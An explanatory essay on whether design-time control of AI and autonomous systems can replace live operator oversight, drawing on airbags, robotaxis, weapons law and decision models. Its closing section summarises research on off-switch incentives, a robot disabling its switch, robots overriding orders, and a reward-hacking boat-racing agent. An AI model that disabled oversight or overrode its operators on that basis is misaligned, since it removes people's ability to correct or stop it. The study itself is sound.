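# Can strong design-time control make up for weak operator control of AI?

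## What design-time control and operator control mean

Before a machine runs, people can control it by specifying what it should do, testing it, certifying it and building limits into it. While it runs, they can approve its actions, correct it or switch it off. Many systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) act too fast, too far away or in too great a number for a person to supervise them well, so engineers, armies and regulators have shifted control to the design stage. Can this earlier control make up for missing supervision? The same question arises with much simpler machines, such as the car airbag.

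In a moderate to severe crash, an airbag's control unit triggers an inflator that fills the bag with gas in less than a twentieth of a second, according to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. That is too fast for a driver to approve or stop. Engineers decide in advance when the airbag will fire by setting a threshold, which for frontal airbags is generally a crash as hard as hitting a solid barrier at 8 to 14 miles per hour. NHTSA credits frontal airbags with saving more than 50,000 lives over 30 years, and hardly anyone now objects that they fire without a human's approval.

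In its January 2010 report *Special Crash Investigations*, NHTSA estimated that inflating airbags had killed more than 290 people in minor to moderate crashes since 1990. About two thirds were passengers, and more than nine in ten of those passengers were children and infants. First-generation airbags fired the same way for everyone. Having a person approve each firing was never an option, so the remedy was better design and better habits. Manufacturers added sensors that hold the bag back or soften it for a small occupant, and a public campaign moved children to the back seat. For 2008, the agency confirmed one death.

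A driverless taxi has a harder job than an airbag, which does one thing, once, in response to an event that nearly always calls for it. The taxi drives for hours among failed traffic signals, police officers directing traffic by hand and fire engines that need to get past, and its designers cannot list in advance everything it will meet. An autonomous weapon also faces an enemy who tries to fool it, and because its purpose is to do harm, whether a strike is right may depend on who is in the building at that moment. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that whoever activates such a weapon does not know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack.

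### Before release, at activation and in use

Design-time control covers everything people decide about a system before its release: its specification, training, testing, certification and built-in limits. Certification is a formal finding that the system meets stated requirements. Designers also set an operating domain, the conditions they built and tested the system for, such as places, weather, speeds and tasks. In driving, this is called the "operational design domain". *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual understanding that a human driver is responsible outside that domain.

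Some built-in limits take effect only while the system is running. A runtime monitor watches the system as it runs and triggers a preset response when the system crosses a limit. One example is the seat sensor that keeps a passenger airbag from firing at a small child. Often the preset response is to enter a safe state, which the system can reach by itself and in which it does little or no harm. Finding a safe state is not always easy. As the ICRC observes, an immediate stop can be dangerous for a car travelling at speed on a busy highway, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

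Deployment settings are the limits that the user chooses at activation, such as place, duration and permitted targets. A commander might release a weapon only inside a marked area, against one category of military objective, for a limited period. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* places commanders between the developers who build a weapon and the operators who run it, and suggests that operators may have the least control of the three. Airbags can have a deployment setting too. NHTSA authorises an on-off switch in a few cases, such as when a child must ride in front so that the driver can monitor a medical condition. Authors disagree about how to classify these choices. An expert panel cited by the ICRC counts activation as "control in use", while others count anything done before the critical moment as advance control. The classification matters because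 a user who can do nothing after launch may still have exercised considerable control just before it.

Operator control is a person's ability to approve, supervise, correct, override or stop the system while it runs. Military writers grade it by the person's place in the decision "loop", and the philosopher Wood (2026) gives the standard definitions. A human *in the loop* has a direct part in the system's decisions, for instance by authorising each shot. A human *on the loop* lets the system carry out its task but can override it at any time. Nobody can guide or override an *off-the-loop* system, such as the airbag, after its release.

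Robotaxis don't fit the scheme well. Waymo, the largest American operator, has staff who help its vehicles from a distance, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes them as neither driving nor continuously monitoring any vehicle. They answer questions from the vehicle's software, which can use or discard the answers, so they have less control than an override would give them. But the company can also order its whole fleet to pull over, which is more than advice. The ICRC's remark that a system may have several loops helps explain this, because a person can be outside the loop that steers and brakes and still be on the loop that sets the vehicle's goals.

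### Two published versions of the distinction

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at TNO, a Dutch research institute, divide control by when humans exercise it. *Prior control* is what humans do before a moral problem arises, and *real-time control* is what they do as it arises. Prior control allows time to deliberate, but the longer the gap before the dilemma, the less the person knows about the circumstances. With real-time control, the person can know all the circumstances if someone communicates them properly, but often has no time to think. The researchers advise making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

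How much a person has decided in advance depends on how precisely they described the target. Van Diggelen and colleagues give a series of naval examples. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that humans finished making when they launched it. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognises the acoustic signature of a ship, so its makers and users have chosen a kind of target but not a particular ship. When an unmanned vessel neutralises any contact its software classifies as a threat, people have left open what will count as one. At some point in this series, the machine starts replacing a human decision instead of carrying one out, and van Diggelen and colleagues concede that only expert judgment can determine where.

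Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compared American policies on autonomous weapons and self-driving cars and found two means of control in both. *Direct control* is a person's ability to drive, override or intervene, on the spot or remotely. *Indirect control*, or control-by-design, consists of the verification and testing that make a system predictable and reliable enough to trust, and ethical guidance for situations such as an unavoidable crash. They found the ethical guidance relatively undeveloped. They also report that some states allow a car with no human driver in it if the car can reach a "minimal risk condition", the road regulators' term for a safe state, after a malfunction.

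The division between design-time and operator control does not match the division between prior and direct control. A mission plan that an officer writes an hour before launch is prior control, but no engineer designed it. Direct control also depends on design, because a stop button works only if somebody built the link, the display and the delay that give a person a chance to press it. Good design can therefore strengthen operator control as well as replace it, and a regulator who treats the two as a trade-off will miss some of the best options.

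### How operator control becomes weak

According to the ICRC, a person supervising from on the loop needs to know what is happening, have enough time to act and have a way to act. Operator control is weak when any of these is missing, when one person has too many systems to supervise, or when the person's approval has become a formality.

The communication link may fail because the machine is in a tunnel, an enemy is jamming the signal, or the power is out. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out cellular networks along with the traffic lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of an earthquake or fire leaving hundreds of vehicles stopped in the road, out of contact with the staff who could help.

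Operators can have working controls but too little time or information to use them. The ICRC recounts cases in which human-supervised air defence systems shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. It also cites the crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example of how handing an aircraft from autopilot to a pilot who doesn't know its current state can be catastrophic, even though the pilot then has full command of the controls.

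The same San Francisco blackout is also an example of too many systems per person. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a spike in requests created a backlog, and delayed vehicles added to the congestion. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. The fleet had grown to about 4,000 by October, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would require around 470 people on duty at the February ratio. Whether 43 vehicles per person is too many depends on how often the vehicles need help. None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's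 inquiry disclosed that figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo responded to the backlog by shifting control towards design time, giving the software information about regional power cuts so that vehicles could cross dark junctions more decisively.

Human approval could be a formality even before AI. In ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the organisation's law blog, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have approved the target before take-off. The pilot flies within range, the bomb's computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the release, typically without seeing the target. Ekelhof thinks that people who ask whether the pilot makes a decision are looking for control in the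 wrong place, because an entire organisation has already exercised it. The example does show that a person pressing the release is weak evidence of human judgment.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase *meaningful human control* is an attempt to name what such a finger lacks. Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, coined it while urging Britain to regulate autonomous weapons. UN negotiators now prefer "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Many critics hold that no weapon is ethical or lawful without meaningful human control, and *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) reviews this demand. The most influential account, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, sets two conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues restate. *Tracking* requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons that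 matter in the circumstances, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to a room's temperature but not its humidity. *Tracing* requires that the system's behaviour, abilities and possible effects lead back to at least one person who designs or interacts with it and who properly understands it, both technically and morally. Since that person may be a designer, the conditions do not obviously require a live operator. This leaves room for Wood's argument that limits set in advance can suffice, and for Cummings's comparison of human certification with human control in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

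### Three senses of "compensate"

Design-time control makes up for weak operator control if it matches what good operator control would have provided, meaning control by a competent person with time, information and a working link to the machine. Doing better than an overloaded supervisor is easier and may be reason enough to deploy a machine, but it is not enough to meet this standard.

Design-time control can match a good operator's control in safety, responsiveness or accountability. It matches in safety if the machine causes no more deaths, injuries or damage than a good operator would have allowed. It matches in responsiveness, which is close to tracking, if the machine's behaviour changes with the facts of the situation as a good operator's would. It matches in accountability, which is close to tracing, if an inquiry after a failure can find people who understood the system, had authority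 over it and can answer for what it did. A design may pass one of these tests and fail another, so the evidence on any machine has to be assessed against all three.

The first airbags saved thousands of people but could not distinguish a grown man from an infant. The ICRC gives the example of an anti-personnel mine, which can be perfectly reliable, detonating whenever a certain weight presses on it, even though nobody can foresee who will set it off. A 1997 treaty banned such mines after they severely harmed civilians. A taxi that stops in the road during a blackout may injure no one and still do something no sensible driver would do.

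A system that once passed may no longer do so because of *distribution shift* or *field learning*. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system's makers trained and tested it and those in which it operates. It undermines both safety and responsiveness, because a machine that behaves predictably in one environment may not do so in another. Field learning is learning that changes a system's behaviour after release. It might make the system more responsive to local conditions, but also leave its designers responsible for behaviour they never tested and perhaps cannot explain.

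## Philosophical and legal arguments about control exercised in advance

Most of the argument over whether people can control a machine before it runs concerns weapons, because campaigners want to ban those that select their own targets. Three authors argue that decisions made in advance can provide this control, but each points to different people. McFarland, in *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog, points to the programmers who write a weapon's software. Cummings, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, points to the officials who approve a target and those who certify the weapon. Wood points to the soldiers who deploy it.

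### Software as an earlier human decision

McFarland describes an autonomous weapon as a weapon connected to a computer that takes in sensor readings and sends out instructions. People write the computer's program, so they decide when the weapon attacks and how it responds to changes around it. On this view, an army chooses between a decision someone makes during the attack and a decision procedure that people defined earlier and a machine carries out, never between a human decision and a machine decision. The procedure need not resemble how a person would decide.

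This is a useful correction to talk of machines "taking over", but it establishes little about the quality of the control. Every program has human authors, so even a weapon that fired at anything warm would count as humanly controlled. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) distinguishes causal control from the rational control that grounds responsibility. Someone acting under a powerful drug or a phobia has only causal control, because they cause their own movements but cannot respond to good reasons for stopping. Programmers always have causal control over a weapon, but whether they also have rational control depends on how well their procedure fits the situations the weapon encounters.

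McFarland accepts a condition of this kind. Armies should use autonomous weapons only as far as someone can show that the weapons will operate within the commander's intent and the law, and in some operations that may require a person in or on the loop. The argument therefore depends mostly on testing. A commenter on the post asked how programmers could control what a machine learned after they had finished with it. The reply was that developers would have to restrict in advance what the machine could learn. The reply left open whether lawyers would need to review each new behaviour or could review the learning process once.

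### Certifying the target and the weapon

Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, begins with two cases in which people attacked the wrong target. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on an airborne radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same plane, who was talking to the fighters, did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

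In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign in Yugoslavia, an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the officials who reviewed the target missed the mistake.

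Cummings concludes that the most meaningful control over an offensive weapon is the decision, made in advance, about which targets to attack and under what conditions. Certification would take place at two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the military buyer would prove by rigorous testing that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than a person could in similar circumstances. The Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this design standard for buildings, bridges and other fixed, well-mapped targets. It navigates by comparing the ground with stored digital scenes, without machine learning, and can hit a target more than 1,000 miles away to within metres. Cummings thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that met the same standard for moving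 targets.

The two cases do not support this proposal equally. The F-15 pilots had live control but lacked the time and information that good operator control requires, so a machine could outperform them and still do worse than a well-informed operator. In Belgrade, the control exercised in advance failed, and a more accurate weapon would only have hit the wrong building more reliably. Cummings replies that the line of accountability there was at least clear, which is a real advantage but did not protect the people in the embassy. Some weapons carry a camera that gives the pilot a last chance to notice a wrong target and steer the weapon away. Cummings has little confidence in this safeguard, because the pilot has very little time and may be in danger.

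The design layer's larger problem, as Cummings admitted in 2019, was that nobody yet knew how to certify a weapon that relied on learned vision. In one experiment, a deep-learning program recognised a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in their normal positions, but made mistakes when the same vehicles lay at odd angles. Overturned vehicles are common on battlefields, though rare on roads. Engineers could not predict when such a program would make a mistake, and did not know how to test for it. Cummings wanted people to keep identifying any target that moves or appears unexpectedly until engineers knew how to do so.

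### Limits set by the person who deploys the weapon

Wood begins with an office thermostat that someone sets to 72°F and that then runs the heating and air conditioning. Wood then adds sensors that estimate how warm the occupant feels. One day the occupant wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for a visiting colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous. In Wood's view, the occupant controlled the temperature throughout but forgot about the colleague, and it was the occupant's job rather than the thermostat's to know about the illness.

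The military counterpart is an off-the-loop anti-tank weapon. Its radar, acoustic and seismic sensors reliably distinguish tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machines. A deployer who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still deployed. The deployer can narrow the possible outcomes further by requiring several sensors to agree before the weapon fires, loading a list of markings it must not strike, or setting it to deactivate after an hour. On soft ground, where a tank makes little vibration, the deployer might switch off the seismic sensor.

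Wood borrows two terms from Sean Welsh, another writer on autonomous weapons. The *policy loop* is the process of setting the rules that a weapon follows, and the *firing loop* is the process of carrying them out when it fires. Wood argues that for control to be meaningful, people must be in the policy loop but need not be in the firing loop.

A person can also be in the firing loop and have little control. Wood calls a system *will-extending* when its users decide what they want, understand the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and use it to get that result. With a *will-offloading* system, users leave the decision to the system. The main example is software that recommends targets to an analyst. The analyst approves every strike, but sees the recommendation first, tends to trust it, and may end up simply carrying out what the software recommends. A weapon with nobody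 in the loop may therefore be under firmer human control than one that needs a person's approval to fire.

This argument depends on strong assumptions. Wood assumes that states and soldiers act in good faith, since no rule about control would restrain people who did not. Deployers must also know the weapon's limitations and how to work around them. Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field, because people would no longer have ultimate control over the program. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the clever thermostat, which Wood counts as controlled while suggesting that it might use machine learning to get better at judging its owner's comfort.

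Of these assumptions, the knowledge of limitations is the hardest to satisfy. The deployer can plan around bulldozers because someone has discovered that the weapon confuses them with tanks. The overturned fire engine in Cummings's example is one of an unknown number of weaknesses that nobody has listed, and such a weakness can exist in a program that stopped learning long before release. The deployer can guard against undiscovered errors only by setting very tight limits on the weapon's use.

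### Reasons that arise on the spot

Wood meant the thermostat as an objection to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. They take tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. A weapon that meets this condition would therefore detect any children near its target and behave differently because of them. A good test record does not prove that a weapon would do this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves and huskies without error by relying on the snow behind the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

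The reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers, its programmers or even legislators. But in passages that Wood quotes, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons do not meet the tracking condition, because these weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires and are not flexible enough to adjust to the morally relevant features of their surroundings.

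Wood answers that international law nowhere requires a weapon to respond to reasons, and that no weapon does. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air still controls it, even though that use is criminal. A gust of wind does not remove control, because meaningful control would then depend on the weather.

That is right about rifles, but a bullet lands within seconds, before the judgment behind it can go out of date. A weapon that searches for an hour gives a farmer time to start work early. Wood partly concedes this, saying that precautions must increase with the distance and delay between release and impact. If the weapon kills a bulldozer driver, Wood holds that the deployer was in control and had accepted a known risk, so somebody can be held accountable. But responsiveness was missing, because neither the weapon nor any person was in a position to react to the driver. Limits set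 in advance can make such an encounter unlikely, and if they make it unlikely enough, the missing responsiveness may matter very little. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and much of their disagreement is about how confident a planner can be that nothing relevant will change inside the boundary before the weapon switches itself off.

### How much planning can settle

The Dutch government has defended a "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), find this too permissive. Planners can decide in advance to attack a military site whose position they already know, but they cannot assess a target that first turns up during the mission. Where civilians are present, the state still owes them a duty of care after giving up its means of influencing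 what happens. Loitering weapons, which search an area for a long time, make this worse because the conditions that justified the launch may cease to hold while the weapon is still in the air.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a set of "if-then" rules, since they also reject the opposite extreme of a single strict rule for every weapon. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the weapon's capabilities, and the "then" part sets one of five levels of control, adapted from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. States would have to agree internationally on every exception to the two highest levels.

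| Level | Who does what | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | When planners have already fixed the target, or in places without civilians, such as high seas and deserts |
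| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can abort | For purely defensive systems, such as shields against incoming rockets |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no human part after activation | Never, unless limits on area and time are so tight that every targeting decision traces to a person |

Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would each move a weapon back towards the top of the table, because they make its behaviour harder to predict.

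This scheme and Cummings's differ on how to handle a missile fired at a fixed building. Cummings would launch a certified Tomahawk without further human checks. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have someone confirm before the attack that nothing relevant had changed. Cummings objects that this last check often falls to a person under great stress, whose confirmation may be worth little. But the person checking need not be a pilot in danger, and even a modest chance of noticing a group of schoolchildren outside the building seems worth having if the check doesn't introduce new errors.

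The British Brimstone missile, which uses the same kind of radar as Wood's anti-tank weapon, raises a similar disagreement. An operator can designate a "kill box" and leave the missile to find a target inside it. Wood would presumably call this will-extending if the operator knew that the box held tanks and no bulldozers. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a missing link, because the operator has chosen an area and a type of target, but not the particular vehicle. They treat it as a borderline case and advise against an exception, but they accept a salvo fired at a specific line of tanks that the operator has identified, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They point out that an earlier Brimstone, which worked only autonomously, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target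 by laser. This shows that one military user was unwilling to rely on the kill box in that war, but not that every use of one would be wrong.

*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), is stricter. It calls for human control over individual attacks, not only over the operation as a whole, and argues that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee it. Wood calls this requirement a ban in disguise. It would outlaw missile defences and the active protection systems on vehicles. Hardly anyone objects to these systems, which have to react faster than a person can. The requirement might also outlaw older weapons that scatter several warheads, since whoever launches them cannot choose what each warhead hits.

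Missile defence is a good counterexample to a uniform rule, but it does not show that control at the planning stage is enough. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), human operators who can intervene supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, including defensive systems of this kind. Amoroso and Tamburrini can therefore allow such systems at level L4 and still reject a weapon that searches a town for targets without human supervision.

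Human Rights Watch and IHRC also give a reason for live control that does not depend on how well it works. They argue that a machine cannot comprehend the value of a life, so letting it determine who dies offends human dignity however accurate it is. McFarland suggests treating this as a separate demand for human involvement rather than as a theory of control. That seems right, because better testing would not answer the dignity objection, and the problem of the farmer on the bulldozer remains even for people who reject that objection.

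### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

One duty in the law of war seems to require someone to pay attention after launch. It comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty to protect victims of international armed conflicts. According to the ICRC's summary of article 57(2)(b), the precautions attackers must take include cancelling or suspending an attack, as far as is feasible, once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time.

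A preset abort rule might take the place of an operator who can call off an attack. Designers might program a weapon to break off when its sensors detect a child, when the target leaves a marked area or when an hour has passed. Cummings imagines a future missile that detects a child in the last seconds and diverts to a less harmful spot, which no operator could make today's version of the missile do. McFarland thinks that relying on an autonomous weapon may satisfy the precautionary duties in some circumstances.

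Designers even decide what a system does when its operator doesn't answer. Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a drone that asks permission to strike a vehicle about to enter a residential area. The operator is still deliberating when the window for the strike is about to close, so the drone fires, and six noncombatants die. If its designers had programmed it to hold fire without an answer, those six people would not have died, even with the same slow operator.

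The ICRC nonetheless holds that a self-deactivation mechanism, a sensor-based fuse or a similar feature does not by itself meet the legal requirement. It argues that instructions issued beforehand cannot be enough when the treaty imposes a duty that continues during the attack. It also considers the attack to start when someone activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. On that reading, if a weapon loiters for an hour, the duty applies for that whole hour.

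The practical reason behind the legal one is that an abort rule reacts only to facts that somebody listed and a sensor can measure. Suppose a commander learns by radio that refugees are crossing the area in trucks. The weapon's sensors would not trigger an abort if those trucks looked like its targets. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks carrying soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Similarly, a weapon that mistakes a bulldozer for a tank will not apply a rule against hitting bulldozers.

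The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot escape the duty to cancel an attack by choosing a weapon that cannot be stopped, because the choice of weapon is itself subject to precautions. If an attacker could practicably have used another weapon that allowed a person to intervene and so reduced civilian harm, the law may require that weapon. This answers a defender of off-the-loop weapons who might argue that the duty requires nothing more after launch, since cancelling is no longer feasible, as with an artillery shell. For weapons that do not allow timely intervention, the ICRC wants a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup that deactivates them when they no longer serve their military purpose.

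This is the position of the ICRC, an influential humanitarian organisation, not a court's ruling. Trabucco notes in the Modern War Institute piece that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, only compliance with its rules. But the ICRC itself describes what control in advance would involve. Commanders would have to assess the lawfulness of every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period of its activity, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks they can do this only under strict limits, such as restricting attacks to objects that are military by nature, like warships and radars, where no civilians are present. Within those limits, an abort rule might cover nearly everything necessary, because little could become apparent that the planners had not considered. In a city, over several hours, a person who is still receiving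 information can respond to developments the planners did not consider, which no preset rule can do.

### Responsibility for a case nobody foresaw

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines a *responsibility gap* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 about machines that learn as they operate. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, it seems unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmer may have warned that the machine would sometimes attack the wrong target, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths.

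In the legal version of the argument, Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that commanders, engineers, programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon could each plead a limited role and the system's unpredictability. A court cannot convict any of them without finding intent, knowledge or recklessness. Human Rights Watch and IHRC add that superiors are liable for a subordinate's crimes only if they could have prevented or punished them, and a commander could do neither with an independent machine. They propose making it a crime to use any weapon without meaningful human control, even if the weapon does nothing unlawful.

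But responsibility does not normally require foreseeing the exact case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a driver who causes an accident while too drunk to avoid it. The driver is responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to cases involving several people. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that it will let the pilot do what a pilot ought to do. Its designers have a duty to make that check possible. If the pilot has done everything that could be expected, responsibility may pass back to designers who did not properly understand their system.

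So designers can be responsible for a case they did not foresee, if they should have foreseen cases of that kind. That covers a soldier who launches Wood's anti-tank weapon near a building site, and an engineer who knew about the bulldozers and told nobody. Weapons with learned vision are a harder case, because their makers know there will be errors but cannot say which. If such a weapon was badly tested, there is a convincing argument that releasing it was the culpable choice, like the driver's drinking. But if the makers tested it as thoroughly as anyone knew how, and it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, it is difficult to name a person who did wrong when it kills a family because of an error nobody had discovered. Wood would rightly say that every weapon carries some risk of this sort, but a person who throws a grenade at least understands how it can go wrong.

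Civil liability can cover some harms that criminal law does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. Cummings wants the United States to stop indemnifying weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents. This would give manufacturers a financial reason to look for errors before release, including errors for which no court could convict anyone.

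## Decision models of when a live override adds value

The weapon's planners did not allow for the farmer who starts work early on a bulldozer. How much such cases weaken the argument for design-time control depends on how often they arise, how much damage they do and how reliably an operator would catch them. Simple decision models quantify all three and show that adding an operator can make a system worse.

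### Why a specification is always incomplete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing a machine to writing a contract. An ideal contract would cover every situation, but economists and legal scholars concluded long ago that this is routinely impossible. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People fail to think of some situations, decide that others are not worth the drafting time, and leave out conditions that no court could verify. AI designers face similar limits, and they also have goals that they don't know how to train a machine to pursue. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. The program scored highly by circling among the targets and never finished the race.

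A robot that earns a reward only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase that turns up in its path. A hired worker whose contract doesn't mention vases walks around it, because law and custom supply what the contract leaves out. A general rule against disturbing things would not fix the robot, because the boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, which would matter far more than the vase.

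People who expect to learn more later may deliberately leave a term open and settle it once they know the facts. Someone must then have the right to settle it, and a standard result in economics gives that right to the party whose unwritten decisions most affect the joint outcome, who need not be the operator. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is the capacity to carry a decision out. A supervisor with a stop button and no view of the scene has little real authority. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building machines that can consult human norms as the worker does, which would improve design rather than supervision.

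An incomplete objective can do more damage the longer a machine pursues it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things, a machine whose objective includes only some of them, and limited resources that force trade-offs. In its example, the designers of a system that recommends online content care about advertising revenue, good engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but reward only revenue and engagement. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The paper proves that under certain conditions, including that the neglected qualities can fall far enough, pursuing any fixed incomplete objective eventually leaves the person worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. The theorem does not apply to an airbag, because an airbag does not keep optimising. For systems that keep optimising, the remedy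 in the model is to revise the objective at regular intervals, which resembles a software update more than a live override.

The cybernetician Ashby reached a related conclusion in 1956 with the *law of requisite variety*. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) explains that a controller of something with ten possible states needs an appropriate response for each one. Built-in responses therefore fail when an eleventh state appears. A person may be able to improvise a response, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) counts having too little time to react as another lack of variety. *The CASE Framework* (2026) applies the law to fleets of software agents that choose their own path through a task. It cites work arguing that a one-time audit cannot be the only oversight of such a fleet, and other work conceding that human review breaks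 down at the agents' speed and scale.

### The off-switch game

A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do it while switched off, so even this harmless goal gives it a reason to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have a reason to leave the switch alone. In their game, the robot considers an action whose value to a person, U, may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both receive the same payoff, so the robot gains by waiting exactly when the person's decision adds value. The game therefore also models when a live override is worth having.

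If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

The first term is the average result when the person decides. The second is the better of the average results from acting and from switching off without asking. A perfectly rational person allows every good action and blocks every bad one, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether U is good or bad. But if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake.

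Real people do make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a person who sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. An operator is worth more when the robot is uncertain and the operator's approval closely tracks the action's true value, and less when the robot has good reason to be confident. For example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor.

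These results assume that the person knows the value of the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) splits the information between the two players. In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the deletion code suits version 1.0 or 2.0.

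| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always waits for approval, the person does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and blocking it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The pair does better, averaging 7/4, if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits for approval only on new code. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side has all the information the other has, that side can safely decide alone. A live override therefore adds value only if the operator has relevant information that the machine lacks. The commander who hears by radio about refugees has such information, but a supervisor who only watches the machine's own display may not.

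### Obedience and a wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) replaces the off switch with a series of orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot can obey each order literally, or treat the orders as evidence of what the person wants and act on its best estimate. The paper proves that a robot that estimates optimally never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that strict obedience is optimal only if the person never errs. The more error-prone the person, the more the robot eventually gains by acting on its own estimate, although it learns more slowly from bad orders.

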